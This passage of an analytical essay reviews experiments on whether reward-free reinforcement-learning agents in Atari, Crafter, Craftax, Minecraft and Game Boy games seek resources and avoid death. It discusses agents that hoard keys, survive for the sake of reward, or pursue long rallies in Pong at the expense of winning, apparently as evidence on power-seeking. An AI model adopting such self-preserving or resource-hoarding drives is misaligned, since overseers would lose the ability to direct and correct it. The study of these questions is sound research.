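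This incentive to hoard has limits. If trees are close by, an agent with no wood could gather some within the nine steps, so already holding it is worth less. If no action spends or drops wood, nine pieces leave the agent with a single possible outcome, just as an empty inventory does. Holding an item therefore increases empowerment only if the rules let the agent control the item or use it to control something else, and if a replacement would take too long to get.

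Taking the key can lower empowerment while raising the maximum possible state entropy. Suppose the door is open, the state records whether the agent has the key, and the agent looks far enough ahead to reach every cell with time to spare. Before it takes the key, it can reach 200 states. Afterwards, it can reach only 100, because it can't put the key down. Taking the key therefore lowers its empowerment by one bit, but raises the ceiling on its state entropy by one bit. With a locked door and a short horizon, the key raises empowerment instead, because an agent at the door can go through at once if it has the key, but would otherwise have to go back for it and might run out of steps.

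In the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to save keys instead of using them at the first opportunity. The level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, and opening a door uses up the key. To finish the level, the player has to enter a room behind two locked doors, which means leaving two doors that are easier to reach closed. Burda and colleagues report that agents trained with both the RND bonus and the game's reward had too little incentive to save keys, and discovered this strategy only rarely. Opening those doors also earned points immediately, so the failure can't be attributed to novelty alone.

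But the bonus probably didn't help much. In most of these experiments, Burda and colleagues discounted it by 1% per step, so a bonus 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one. An agent that valued empowerment over a long enough horizon would have had more reason to wait before using a key, since each unused key lets it choose which door to open.

Empowerment is not a method of exploration, and Salge and colleagues state that they did not design it as one. If an agent knows little about its surroundings but already has a lot of influence over them, empowerment gives it no reason to explore further. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine that illustrates this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* At the start, the agent can either turn off a display to find out whether an alarm will ever ring, or keep the display on and control the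 digits it shows. An agent that maximizes empowerment always keeps the display on, because turning it off would end its control over the digits.

State entropy has a different weakness because it fully counts random variety. In another of their examples, a world with three states, every policy that maximizes entropy lets chance decide which state the agent lands in, and the agent then stays there. Letting chance decide teaches the agent nothing about how the world works. An agent that seeks coverage might therefore prefer a flickering screen to a full inventory. Empowerment subtracts random variety because the agent doesn't control it.

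These contrasts might suggest more experimental evidence about empowerment than there is. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, distinguish being in control from exerting control. Their example is a hiker who can either stay on a mountain peak, from which many trails lead down, or walk down different trails. An agent maximising potential empowerment, the quantity defined above, would stay on the peak. Effective empowerment measures how much influence a particular policy exerts, so an agent maximising it would use the trails.

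Ji and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work maximizes the potential form at scale in complex, continuous settings, while many skill-learning methods maximize something like the effective form. Most agents trained on these objectives therefore learn to use their options, so they are not good evidence about whether an agent would hoard options.

The empowerment scores that Lidayan and colleagues report for Crafter also reflect what a player has learned, apart from any items it holds. Each score sums the empowerment of all states, using only the transitions the player has experienced and treating untried actions as having random outcomes. The score therefore rises as the player learns what actions do, even if the player ends the game with nothing. This may help explain why empowerment kept rising in their data after entropy levelled off.

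Resources can also have value because an agent would stop moving without them. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the goal of behaviour is variety in future paths of actions and states. Agents with this goal look for resources so that they can keep moving. Food can be valuable to them even if it opens no new place and adds no visible item, because a living agent can keep varying its actions in familiar surroundings. This value also depends on the environment's rule that an agent can no longer act once it runs out of food.

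## Staying alive and clearing levels in Atari games

Most Atari games are more forgiving than a world in which starvation is final, because a player who loses the last life starts again from the beginning. Reward-free agents still learn to avoid dying in these games. The explanation mentioned earlier is that they find nothing new at the beginning. If so, how bad a death is for an agent should depend on where the game puts it afterwards.

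### What a restart costs

Let V(s) be the total intrinsic reward that an agent can expect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted. If death returns the agent to the start and the agent goes on collecting intrinsic reward there, dying in state s costs it

V(s) − V(start).

The start is usually the part of the game that the agent knows best, so V(start) is low and the cost is positive.

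Suppose an agent at the edge of the explored area earns one unit of novelty per step for as long as it stays there, and discounts reward by 1% per step. Its future reward is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 units. Death acts as a gate because the agent earns nothing until it has made its way back. It loses about 10 units if the return takes 10 steps, 63 if it takes 100, and 99 if it takes 500.

Under the same formula, death can carry no penalty or even be an advantage. If the game restarted the agent somewhere just as unfamiliar, the two values would be equal. If the agent were stuck in a room it had fully explored, and the start led to a corridor it had never entered, dying would be the quickest way to something new.

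### Why the end of an episode gives away the task

Many reinforcement learning programs signal the end of an episode to the agent and count no reward after that point. This replaces V(start) with zero, so an agent that dies loses all the reward it could still have received. If the intrinsic reward is never negative, the agent has an incentive to stay alive even if restarting would offer a lot of novelty.

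Burda and colleagues warned that the end-of-episode signal can leak information about the task and so produce behaviour that has nothing to do with curiosity. For example, an agent can get a high score in Breakout if it receives one point of artificial reward for every step it is alive and none when it dies, because a player who lasts longer also scores more. If the reward is negative, the agent will instead try to end the episode as soon as possible.

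The researchers therefore removed the end-of-episode signal from their curiosity experiments, which made death "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring". The agents still avoided dying, and the researchers' explanation is that death returned them to the familiar start of the game. That fits the formula above, but the games always restarted as usual, so the experiments could not show what the agents would do if death led somewhere new.

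The later work on RND gives some evidence that survival and exploration can conflict. Burda and colleagues trained reward-free agents in Montezuma's Revenge with and without a cut-off at "game over". The agents without the cut-off explored more rooms. The researchers compare these agents to a player, Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. She will probably fail, but then she only has to replay familiar parts of the game. An agent that expects no further reward after a game over may be too cautious to try.

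For the game's own points, they kept the cut-off at death, so later rewards didn't count. Without it, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, get itself killed and repeat this forever. An agent trained in a game may therefore avoid death or seek it depending on whether the experimenter counts rewards earned after death.

### Points without a reward for points

The 2018 curiosity study covered 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and five other environments. A neural network reduced each image to a shorter list of features, and each agent's reward was its error in predicting these features. In one version, the network was random and never changed. In another, it learned to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it, which makes the features emphasize the parts of the screen that the agent controls.

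Burda and colleagues report that agents with learned features scored higher than random play in 75% of the 48 Atari games, and agents with random features in 70%. An appendix gives lower figures for most of the training period, 71% and 67%. If curiosity were unrelated to the score, one would expect the agents to beat random play in about half the games, so the connection looks real. But random play is a low standard, and the percentages are based only on scores, so they don't show how often the agents died or what they collected.

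Breakout shows how the connection can arise. The player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points.

1. The game starts with a complete wall. The agent has seen it many times and can predict it well, so it gets little intrinsic reward.
2. When the ball hits a brick, the brick disappears and leaves a gap. As more bricks disappear, the pattern becomes more complicated and less familiar, and the intrinsic reward rises.
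3. The agent can produce new patterns only if it keeps returning the ball. It therefore gets better at this, and points accumulate as a by-product.
4. If the agent runs out of lives, the complete wall comes back. The agent can predict it again, so it loses the source of its reward.

The last step depends on how Breakout restarts. If the reward stayed the same but each new game began with a different, half-demolished wall, the agent would have less reason to keep its last ball in play, although it might still learn to hit bricks.

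Burda and colleagues trained their Super Mario Bros. agent about 100 times longer than earlier researchers had, and then increased the number of parallel copies of the game from 128 to 2,048. With 2,048 copies, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

Some of what the Mario agents learned carried over to other levels. The researchers trained agents on the first level and then continued training them on the second or third, still with curiosity as the only reward. On the second level, agents with either kind of features benefited from the earlier training. On the third, which has a night-time colour scheme, only agents with learned features benefited, and by less. This is evidence that curiosity can teach reusable skills. It is weaker evidence about whether an agent would keep trying to survive under other rules, because death has the same penalty in all these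 levels.

### Where curiosity and the score part ways

A curiosity-driven agent can do worse than random play in games such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score may have little to do with exploration or that the agent may explore inefficiently, but they don't establish which explanation applies to which game. The first is plausible for Ice Hockey because a goal by the opponent also changes the screen, and novelty alone gives the agent no reason to prefer its own goals.

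Pong is more informative because the researchers could see what the agent was doing instead of scoring. Its games grew longer while its score levelled off, and the researchers concluded that it was maximizing the number of times the ball bounced. Winning a point ends the rally, which works against that goal. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that they broke the emulator, which began to cycle through random background colours.

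The Pong agents had learned a skill that the game requires, but they were not using it to win. This suggests that seeking novelty raises the score in games like Breakout, where the designers awarded points for events that also lead to new states, but may not in other games. We would expect this pattern if designers' curricula align novelty with the score, but that explanation can too easily fit any result if one decides which games have a suitable curriculum only after seeing the scores. A better test would sort the 48 games by how closely points follow new content before looking at the agents' scores.

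Points and novelty coincide in only some of the games, so the successes don't show that curiosity leads to competent play in general. Each case of an agent staying alive needs its own explanation, based on what that game does after a death.

### Keys and skulls in Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to collect items as well as survive. An agent acting at random picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. In the RND experiments, Burda and colleagues found that agents trained without the game's reward consistently discovered more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and in one run the agent discovered 21.

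These agents also earned points, because taking a key and opening a door both add to the score. In the setting with the most exploration, four of the five runs reached a best score of 6,700 points. The average human score is 4,753, but comparing an agent's best game with a human average favors the agent.

The agents' scores were not consistently high, and this is more relevant to resource-seeking than their successes. Burda and colleagues explain that an agent had no incentive to keep interacting with objects once this became repetitive. It took keys while they were new or led to new rooms, and could later ignore them. An agent with a lasting tendency to acquire resources would have kept collecting them. The results suggest that acquisition in this game faded as the novelty did, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers tracked the score and the number of rooms and did not count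 keys.

They also noticed that once an agent had obtained all the points it could reliably get, it would often settle into a routine around things that could kill it. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents did something similar in Pitfall!, another Atari adventure game. The researchers suggest that agents rarely experience such situations because they are hard to get into, so these situations still earn a novelty bonus after safer places have stopped earning one.

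An agent with a simple drive to survive would stay away from the skull. Curiosity explains the jumping better, because the agent gets its novelty bonus from being near the danger and has to survive each jump to make the next one. These agents had also trained on the game's points, so their behaviour doesn't clearly show what agents trained without that reward would do. But the jumping appeared when the known points had run out, so the novelty bonus is its most likely cause.

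### When nothing follows death

Defenders of the broader claim can reply that survival gates aren't peculiar to games. An animal that starves doesn't return to a familiar start, and no level designer is needed to make food necessary for further action. The work on occupying future paths of actions and states, introduced earlier, turns this reply into a model. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues define the value of a state as the expected sum

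Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)],

where γ is the discount factor, H(A | sₜ) measures the variety of the agent's actions, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) measures the randomness of their results. The weights α and β set the importance of each. In most of the experiments α is 1 and β is 0, so only the variety of actions counts.

Death is a state whose only action is to stay there forever, so it offers no variety and its value is zero. A living agent with nine possible moves can earn up to ln 9 ≈ 2.20 units per step, or about 220 units in total with a discount of 1% per step. This reward doesn't shrink as the agent's surroundings become familiar, as a curious agent's would.

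Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the model in a small world of four rooms with food in each. Each step used one unit of energy and each step on a food square supplied ten, so the agent had to spend at least a tenth of its time on food to stay alive. The agent wandered through all four rooms when it had plenty of energy, but when it had only five units left, it headed for the food with little or no variation, giving up variety for a few steps to have more of it later. A random walker starved before it had explored much of the world. An agent that received reward for surviving and eating spent most of its time beside one food source.

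In another test, the agent was a mouse that shared an arena with a cat. It often lured the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy but risked being caught to eat when it was close to starving. A simulated four-legged robot, which had to learn to walk, also went straight to a distant food source and then began to roam.

None of these worlds has a tech tree, and the agents weren't looking for novelty. These cases are therefore a counterexample to the idea that reward-free agents seek resources only where designers have made those resources unlock new content. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* describes the principle as inverting the traditional view that curiosity evolved to serve the pursuit of reward.

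Even for the path-occupying agent, survival is a means to occupying paths. In a test with a pole balanced on a moving cart, an agent rewarded only for staying alive kept the pole nearly upright. The path-occupying agent swung it from side to side, although the episode ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees. In a version where half the track responded unreliably to the agent's actions, agents that were also rewarded for random outcomes spent more time on that half, which could shorten their lives considerably.

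### How much of the result is in the rules

The model's survival motive comes from reward that is never negative during life and always zero after death. Burda and colleagues used an artificial reward of the same form, given for being alive, to show how the end of an episode leaks information about the task. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that their framework implicitly incorporates a survival instinct.

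Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also show that a small change in the objective removes the food-seeking. Suppose the agent's reward is the variety of its actions minus the most variety that its current state allows, H(A | s) − ln n(s), where n(s) is the number of available actions. A living agent that chooses evenly among nine moves now gets ln 9 − ln 9 = 0, and a dead agent, which has only one available action, gets ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. They prove that the best policy is then to act at random, whether or not the world contains fatal states. Rewarding variety therefore produces food-seeking only if the agent gets more reward for having more options and death leaves it with fewer.

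Death must also be permanent for the agent to have a reason to look for food. If starvation returned it to the middle of a room with full energy, as an Atari game returns a player to the start with new lives, the agent could refuel by starving. Since it is indifferent to familiarity, it would not mind seeing the same room again. A curious agent, by contrast, avoids death in an Atari game because the start is familiar. Even if death were permanent, it could lose interest in survival once it had nothing left to discover. The two explanations of survival can't simply support each other, because they rely on different rules about what follows death.

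The experimenters also decided how quickly needs grow and how far away the food is. The table compares four of their environments.

| Environment | Energy | Food | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | Falls by 1 per step, maximum 100 | In one corner of each 5-by-5 room | Permanent, by starvation |
| Mouse and cat | Falls by 1 per step, maximum 13 to 20 | In one corner of a 4-by-7 arena | Permanent, by starvation or capture |
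| Four-legged robot | Falls by 1 per step, starts at 200, maximum 400 | One source, which adds 25 units | Permanent, by starvation or a fall |
| Agent and pet | None | None | None |

In the four rooms, the agent is never more than five moves from food, and a full store of energy lasts 100 steps. These numbers matter because the agent discounts the future by 1% per step, so an event 100 steps away has 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and an event 1,000 steps away has less than 0.01%. If the store were much larger, the agent would ignore food for most of its life and look for it only when the store ran low. An agent that waited that long might not reach food in time if it were much further away.

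The last row shows what happens without such needs. In that test, the agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet, but it had no energy to maintain and nothing to gather. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that internal states such as energy, together with fatal states, are critical for producing the interesting behaviour.

The agents in the grid worlds also had the advantage of an exact model of their surroundings, including the effect of food, so they didn't have to discover that eating would keep them alive. The robot learned by trial and error, but its observations included its own energy level and the location of the food. The experiments therefore show what an agent would do about a resource it understands, but not whether it would discover that something is a resource.

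Permanent death is the least artificial of these choices, since destruction is usually final outside games, and to that extent the reply succeeds. It gives reason to expect an agent to pursue whatever keeps it able to act, when that thing runs out and the agent can replace it. It gives little support to a general interest in materials or tools, and none of the experiments included an item that the agent could collect but didn't need.

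### Nine-second episodes on the Game Boy

More recent experiments have tested curiosity rewards in commercial games with richer rules. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) trained agents without any reward from the game itself, in titles from series such as Pokémon, The Legend of Zelda and Bomberman. The reward for a new screen was one minus its similarity to the most similar screen in memory. Some agents also received a reward for text they hadn't seen.

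The agents learned to place bombs in Bomberman, use particular attacks in Pokémon, and trigger new lines of dialogue in Survival Kids, a game about being stranded on an island. But many agents settled on a single rewarding event, such as entering a new map. The memory was reset at the start of every episode, so the same event counted as new each time, and an agent could keep earning the reward without exploring further. The researchers got more variety by training later agents with a memory that already contained everything earlier agents had seen.

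These experiments show very little about survival, because an episode lasted at most 30 button presses, or about nine and a half seconds of play. The game then restarted from a saved position whatever the agent had done. Clearing the memory also made the opening screens count as new again, so a restart no longer had the disadvantage of returning the agent to familiar screens. If the character died within an episode, the first "game over" screen could have earned a reward.

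*GameBoyWorlds* also claims that agents can't clear games of this complexity with curiosity alone. That may be true, but such short episodes can't establish it. Each agent also trained for only 100,000 steps, or about 1.9 million frames, whereas most of the RND experiments used almost two billion.

The researchers tested whether the novel events were useful. They had a language model write guides based on what the curious agents had found, then gave the guides to an agent with specific tasks to complete. Average success rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%. It improved clearly in some games, such as Bomberman Pocket, and fell in others, including both Deja Vu detective games. The guides also depended on how the language model interpreted the findings, so the small gain can't be attributed to curiosity alone. Still, the result suggests that a surprising screen in a commercial game doesn't reliably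 indicate progress.

Survival Kids would suit a longer experiment because its player has to manage hunger and thirst as well as gather materials. An experimenter could let reward-free agents play until they starved, and compare a version that restarts them on the familiar beach with one that restarts them in a part of the island they have never seen. If the agents ate less in the version with the unfamiliar restart, the familiar restart would explain at least part of their apparent interest in staying alive.

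## What reward-free agents collect in Crafter and Minecraft

Crafter records every kind of item a player collects or makes, whereas an Atari score doesn't show how many keys an agent took. Hafner used these records in 2021 to benchmark reward-free agents. RND and Plan2Explore each trained for one million steps, or about 55 hours of play at five steps per second. Hafner repeated the training with ten random seeds, which change the networks' starting weights and the maps, and added an agent that chose every action at random.

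The results are five years old and come from short training runs, but they include a separate figure for every achievement. The table shows some of these figures, each of which is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocked the achievement at least once.

| Achievement | Random | RND | Plan2Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 46.8 |
| Place table | 4.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
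| Make wood pickaxe | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Collect stone | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Collect iron | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Collect drink | 9.3 | 52.1 | 48.7 |
| Eat cow | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Wake up | 93.6 | 7.8 | 47.8 |
| Collect sapling | 50.2 | 34.1 | 25.5 |
| Place plant | 44.6 | 21.4 | 14.0 |
| Overall score | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Both reward-free agents, RND and Plan2Explore, collected wood about twice as often as the random agent and placed a table almost four times as often. They were also more likely to use the wood they collected. RND placed a table in 34% of the episodes in which it collected wood and Plan2Explore in 35%, compared with 18% for the random agent.

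The reward-free agents rarely got further than the table. They made a wooden pickaxe in about 3% of episodes and collected stone in roughly one episode in 170 (RND) or 200 (Plan2Explore). Hafner mentions that they occasionally made stone swords, but the rate rounds to 0.0%. No agent collected any iron.

The reward-free agents also show little sign of an interest in survival. Plan2Explore ate a cow in only 0.7% of episodes and defeated a zombie in 0.2%, compared with 0.4% and 0.1% for the random agent, although Hafner suggests that it foraged for food and defeated monsters more often in order to live longer. RND woke from sleep in just 7.8% of episodes, even though a player who never rests eventually loses health.

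Drinking is the exception. RND drank in more than five times as many episodes as the random agent, a bigger increase than for wood, and the tech tree can't explain this increase because no recipe uses water. Drinking delays death, but it also changes a number on the screen, and lakes look different from grassland, so an agent seeking unfamiliar images might go to them anyway. We can't tell from the success rates which of these explanations is right.

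### Why the agents collected fewer saplings

Saplings lead to almost nothing in Crafter except a fruit, which the reward-free agents ate in 0.0% of episodes. If agents collect items because of what the items unlock, we would expect them to collect wood and neglect saplings. The table fits that prediction, but other explanations are possible.

One possible explanation is that the random agent's rate is unusually high because saplings are easy to get by accident. In Crafter's code, interacting with grass produces a sapling one time in ten and requires no tool. The random agent picks the "interact" action once in 17 steps on average. If it always faced grass, it would have a 1 in 170 chance of getting a sapling at each step, and an even chance of having one after about 118 steps. To get wood, it has to end up facing a tree.

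An agent that walks towards trees and lakes would collect more wood and water. It would also spend less time in front of grass, so it would collect fewer saplings even if it were indifferent to them. Its movement alone could therefore produce much of the pattern in the table, without the agent having any interest in what wood unlocks.

Planting is also easy to do by accident. The random agent planted a sapling in 89% of the episodes in which it collected one, compared with 63% for RND and 55% for Plan2Explore. Planting visibly changes the map, so the lower rates suggest that this change soon stopped being novel for those two agents.

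Differences in episode length can't explain both why RND collects wood more often than the random agent and why it collects saplings less often. If the random agent had a constant chance of getting each item at every step, its episodes would have to be about 2.45 times as long for its wood rate to rise from 24.4% to RND's 49.6%. It would then collect saplings in about 82% of episodes, far above RND's 34.1%. Longer episodes may explain some of the extra wood, but they make the lower sapling rate harder to explain.

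Agents can also learn to collect saplings in a million steps. Hafner trained three with the game's reward, which gives one point for the first sapling in each episode, and they collected saplings in 66.7%, 86.6% and 97.4% of episodes. The reward-free agents probably could have learned to do this too, but their training signal did too little to encourage it.

The reward-free agents collected saplings less often than the random agent, even though a sapling appears in the inventory just as wood does, so having one is also a new state. This is evidence against a general tendency to acquire things. Much of the reward-free agents' lead also disappears when the success rates for all materials and tools, including saplings, are added up. By this count, the random agent obtained an average of 0.75 different kinds per episode, compared with 0.90 for RND and 0.80 for Plan2Explore.

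The contrast between wood and saplings is weaker evidence that the agents collected wood because of what it unlocks, since the two differ in where players find them and how reliably they get them, as well as in their uses.

### How the score counts acquisition

Crafter's overall score combines the success rates of all 22 achievements:

S = exp[(1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1,

where sᵢ is the success rate of achievement i in percent. The logarithm gives extra weight to rare achievements. When RND doubled the random agent's wood rate, it added about 0.69 to the sum. Raising any other achievement from 0% to 1% adds the same amount. Hafner chose this formula so that an agent that explores broadly would beat one that repeats a few easy tasks.

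However, 17 of the 22 achievements involve collecting, making or placing something. These are the sixteen mentioned earlier plus drinking, which Crafter calls "collect drink". The other five are defeating a zombie, defeating a skeleton, eating a cow, waking up and eating a plant, which requires the player to have planted a sapling.

To see how much this matters, imagine an agent that never picks up a material. In every episode, it drinks, eats a cow, defeats a zombie and a skeleton, and wakes from a safe sleep. It would survive far better than any of the agents in the table, but its score would be only

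exp[(5 ln 101)/22] − 1 ≈ 1.85%.

That is below both RND's 2.0% and Plan2Explore's 2.1%. The imaginary agent would get the same score whether it walked the whole map or stayed in one corner.

The ranking also depends on the logarithm in the scoring formula. Adding up the success rates gives the average number of achievements per episode, which is 2.28 for the random agent, 1.90 for RND and 2.08 for Plan2Explore. The random agent comes first by this measure, largely because it wakes up so often. The formula is still reasonable, since waking up repeatedly is hardly exploration, but a higher score doesn't mean that an agent unlocked more achievements in a typical episode.

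Hafner also reports the average reward the game would have given in the last 100,000 steps of training. It was 2.1 for the random agent and Plan2Explore, but 0.7 for RND. Lost health can lower the reward by at most 0.9 per episode, so RND was by then unlocking at most about 1.6 achievements per episode, compared with 1.9 over all of training. Hafner expected something like this, since unsupervised agents may stop pursuing a task after a few repetitions.

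This resembles the behaviour in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents lost interest in objects once interacting with them became repetitive. The evidence is weak, though, because the reported spread around RND's 0.7 is ±1.3, and the missing achievements could be for drinking or waking up rather than collecting wood.

### Adults, children and agents in the same game

If the link between exploring and acquiring were specific to the training methods, people might not show it. Lidayan and colleagues compared 24 adults and 26 children with trained agents in a slightly simplified version of Crafter. The participants could play for up to 20 minutes. A short video explained the buttons, but nobody told them the aim, and they saw no score.

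The researchers trained two kinds of reward-free agent: APT, described earlier, and NovelD, which gives a large bonus for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar situations. They ran each kind 13 times, for one million steps per run. They also trained 13 agents on a reward for staying alive and unlocking achievements, and included an agent that acted at random.

Adults did better on average than the reward-free agents on all five exploration scores. The agents trained on achievements beat the reward-free agents on most of the scores, as expected, since four of the five count achievements. The NovelD agents, which looked for novelty, and the achievement agents, which received points for wood and tools, had similar state entropy and empowerment, so their experience was about equally varied.

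We would expect this if acquisition and coverage coincide in Crafter, but it also results partly from how the researchers define a state. Their definition includes the inventory but not the player's position. A player who crosses a field empty-handed stays in the same state as long as there is grass in front of them. If they stop at a tree and collect three pieces of wood, they pass through four states without moving.

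Entropy and empowerment rose with people's achievement scores, but information gain, a measure of how new a player's transitions between states were, did not correlate significantly with those scores. The researchers suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying many actions in every situation, even though most of those actions have no effect.

The map coverage score is a partial check because it doesn't count items. If entropy reflected exploration in general, people who saw more of the map should also have had higher entropy. Lidayan and colleagues claim the correlation only for the achievement-based scores, so their study doesn't support a link between entropy and map coverage.

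The study could easily have missed a moderate link of this kind, because with 24 adults a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level. The definition of a state also makes such a link harder to find, since changes of position barely count. Settling the question would require computing entropy from the same recordings twice, with and without the inventory, and comparing both results with map coverage.

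The correlations may not be very stable either. An earlier workshop paper from the project, *What Can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, reported that the information-theoretic measures consistently correlated with exploration success in both people and reward-free agents. In the later study, information gain no longer consistently correlated with success in people.

Most of the players had also played Minecraft before (77% of the children and 54% of the adults), and even more had played video games of some kind (92% and 79%). Minecraft players already know that wood is the first step towards tools, so they may collect it in Crafter because they learned to in Minecraft.

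The children's remarks suggest this kind of planning. About 21% of their comments to themselves expressed a goal, such as "now I can get some stones." Among the ten children who talked enough for the analysis, those who stated more goals unlocked more achievements per episode (correlation 0.8). People who collect stone to use it for something else aren't simply looking for new states, so their behaviour is only limited evidence about what a pure novelty-seeker would do.

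### Novelty bonuses alongside the game's reward

Many other agents in Crafter-like games receive both a task reward and a novelty bonus. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Craftax-Classic, a copy of Crafter that runs about 250 times faster. An agent trained in it for one billion steps on the game's reward obtained about 90% of the maximum. It reliably unlocked every achievement except collecting a diamond, which it did fairly often, and eating a plant, which it rarely did.

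The researchers then built a larger game, Craftax, with 65 achievements and nine floors. Players find ladders to reach new floors, and the main use of better weapons and armour is to help them survive there. To see whether novelty bonuses would help, the researchers trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and added one of three bonuses to the game's reward:

- RND's bonus for unfamiliar observations
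- ICM's bonus for situations in which the agent predicts the next observation badly
- E3B's bonus for moving away from what the agent has already seen in the same episode

After one billion steps and ten runs of each method, none of the bonuses improved the agents' results, and E3B significantly lowered them. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the game's reward was already frequent enough to learn from and that the bonuses may have distracted the agents. If so, the experiment doesn't count against the idea that novelty leads to acquisition, because agents that already get points for their first wood, table and pickaxe need a novelty bonus less.

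E3B produced the highest rate of eating plants, which requires a player to collect a sapling, plant it and wait, so agents with a novelty bonus don't always neglect saplings. However, the game also rewarded these agents for each of those steps, so the result doesn't show what the bonus would have achieved alone.

*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) tested RePPO in Craftax for one billion steps, with the game's reward but no exploration bonus. RePPO was competitive with versions of PPO and RND that had bonuses. So when an agent trained with both the game's reward and a novelty bonus makes a pickaxe, that is not evidence that the bonus was the cause.

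Advice from a language model creates a similar problem. An agent that follows advice based on Crafter's written rules, as in the work by Qi and colleagues, may gather wood because it was advised to.

### Reward-free agents since 2021

More recent studies have trained reward-free agents for longer and with better models. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 kinds of intrinsic reward, sorted into three families: curiosity (including RND and other rewards for error or uncertainty), entropy (including APT), and competency (including empowerment and methods for learning distinct skills).

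In Craftax-Classic, each agent explored for five million steps, five times as many as in Hafner's benchmark. The researchers trained a world model on the data the agent gathered, and trained a separate policy inside that model to earn the game's reward. This policy had no influence on exploration, so the exploring agent remained reward-free.

Policies trained on the best exploration data earned 51% as much reward as an agent trained on the task. Much of the game's reward comes from gathering and crafting, so the exploring agents probably did enough of both for the model to learn how they work. But the 51% measures how well those policies could use the data, not how often the exploring agents collected wood. An agent could collect enough wood for the model to learn from and then stop.

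The differences between the families are harder to fit with the idea that wider coverage leads agents to acquire more. Several curiosity methods did well, including a simple one based on prediction error. Many of the entropy and competency methods did no better than random exploration, although entropy methods aim most directly at coverage.

This may have happened because the agents failed to achieve coverage, as APT's low state entropy in the study by Lidayan and colleagues suggests, so it isn't necessarily a sign that coverage doesn't matter. Keller and colleagues suspect that the mathematical approximations behind the competency methods work badly with images. The results therefore show how current methods perform, which may differ from what a perfect maximizer of entropy or empowerment would do.

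The method Never Give Up did best across the tests with images and tasks that build on one another. It multiplies a bonus for states that are new in the current episode by a bonus for states that have been rare across all the agent's episodes. The first bonus could help keep the agent collecting common items, because the first wood of each episode counts as new again. But the second still shrinks as wood becomes familiar, and Keller and colleagues did not test whether this explains the method's success.

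Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, reward an agent for reaching situations with unpredictable futures. They report state-of-the-art coverage in several environments, including Craftax-Classic. In an ideal version of their method, the expected reward for taking action a in state s is

−D_KL[p(s_f | s, a) ‖ p(s_f)].

Here p(s_f | s, a) is the distribution of future states that have followed this action in the agent's experience, and p(s_f) is the distribution of future states across all its experience. D_KL measures how much the two differ. The reward is highest when an action leads to as wide a range of futures as the agent has ever seen.

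The earlier example of a key and two rooms shows how this applies to items. Suppose the agent's past visits are spread evenly over all 120 states, and its future visits will be spread evenly over those it can still reach. If the door is locked, an agent that never takes the key can reach only 20 states, so its reward is log₂(20/120) ≈ −2.58 bits. Once it has the key, it can still reach 100 states, and its reward is −0.26 bits. Having the key therefore raises the reward by 2.32 bits.

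If the door is open, there are 200 states in total. The agent has 100 of them ahead of it with the key and 100 without, so its reward is −1 bit either way and the key is worth nothing. An ideal agent of this type would value the key only for the door it opens. It would also need to have used the key at least once, because the calculation includes only futures it has already experienced.

The agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained were not ideal in this sense, because they estimated the reward with neural networks, and errors in the networks' representations can add to it. An unfamiliar item could attract such an agent for a while just because the networks had not yet learned what usually follows it. The agents' success at covering Craftax-Classic could therefore reflect an interest in what items unlock or an interest in unfamiliar items.

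### Wood without crafting in Minecraft

A Minecraft experiment comes closer to separating these two interests. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) recorded how several agents behaved in three Atari games and in Treechop, a Minecraft task that rewards collecting wood. In the standard version of Treechop, the player starts in a forest with an iron axe and has no crafting actions. The agent can't turn wood into a table or a pickaxe, so collecting it unlocks nothing in the tech tree.

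Five agents played Treechop for 12 million frames each. One learned from the reward for wood, one from RND's novelty bonus, and one from both. Of the other two, one acted at random and one did nothing. The agent trained only on the novelty bonus collected the most wood and so earned the highest task reward, although it never learned from that reward.

This result counts against any claim that reward-free agents gather materials only when a recipe needs them. It is weaker evidence that the agent was interested in having wood, because an agent could collect plenty of it just by hitting trees to see what happened. A tree visibly changes when a player chops it, and Minecraft players automatically pick up loose blocks nearby. The comparison also rests on a single figure for each agent, and the agent that trained only on wood may not have had enough time to learn the task.

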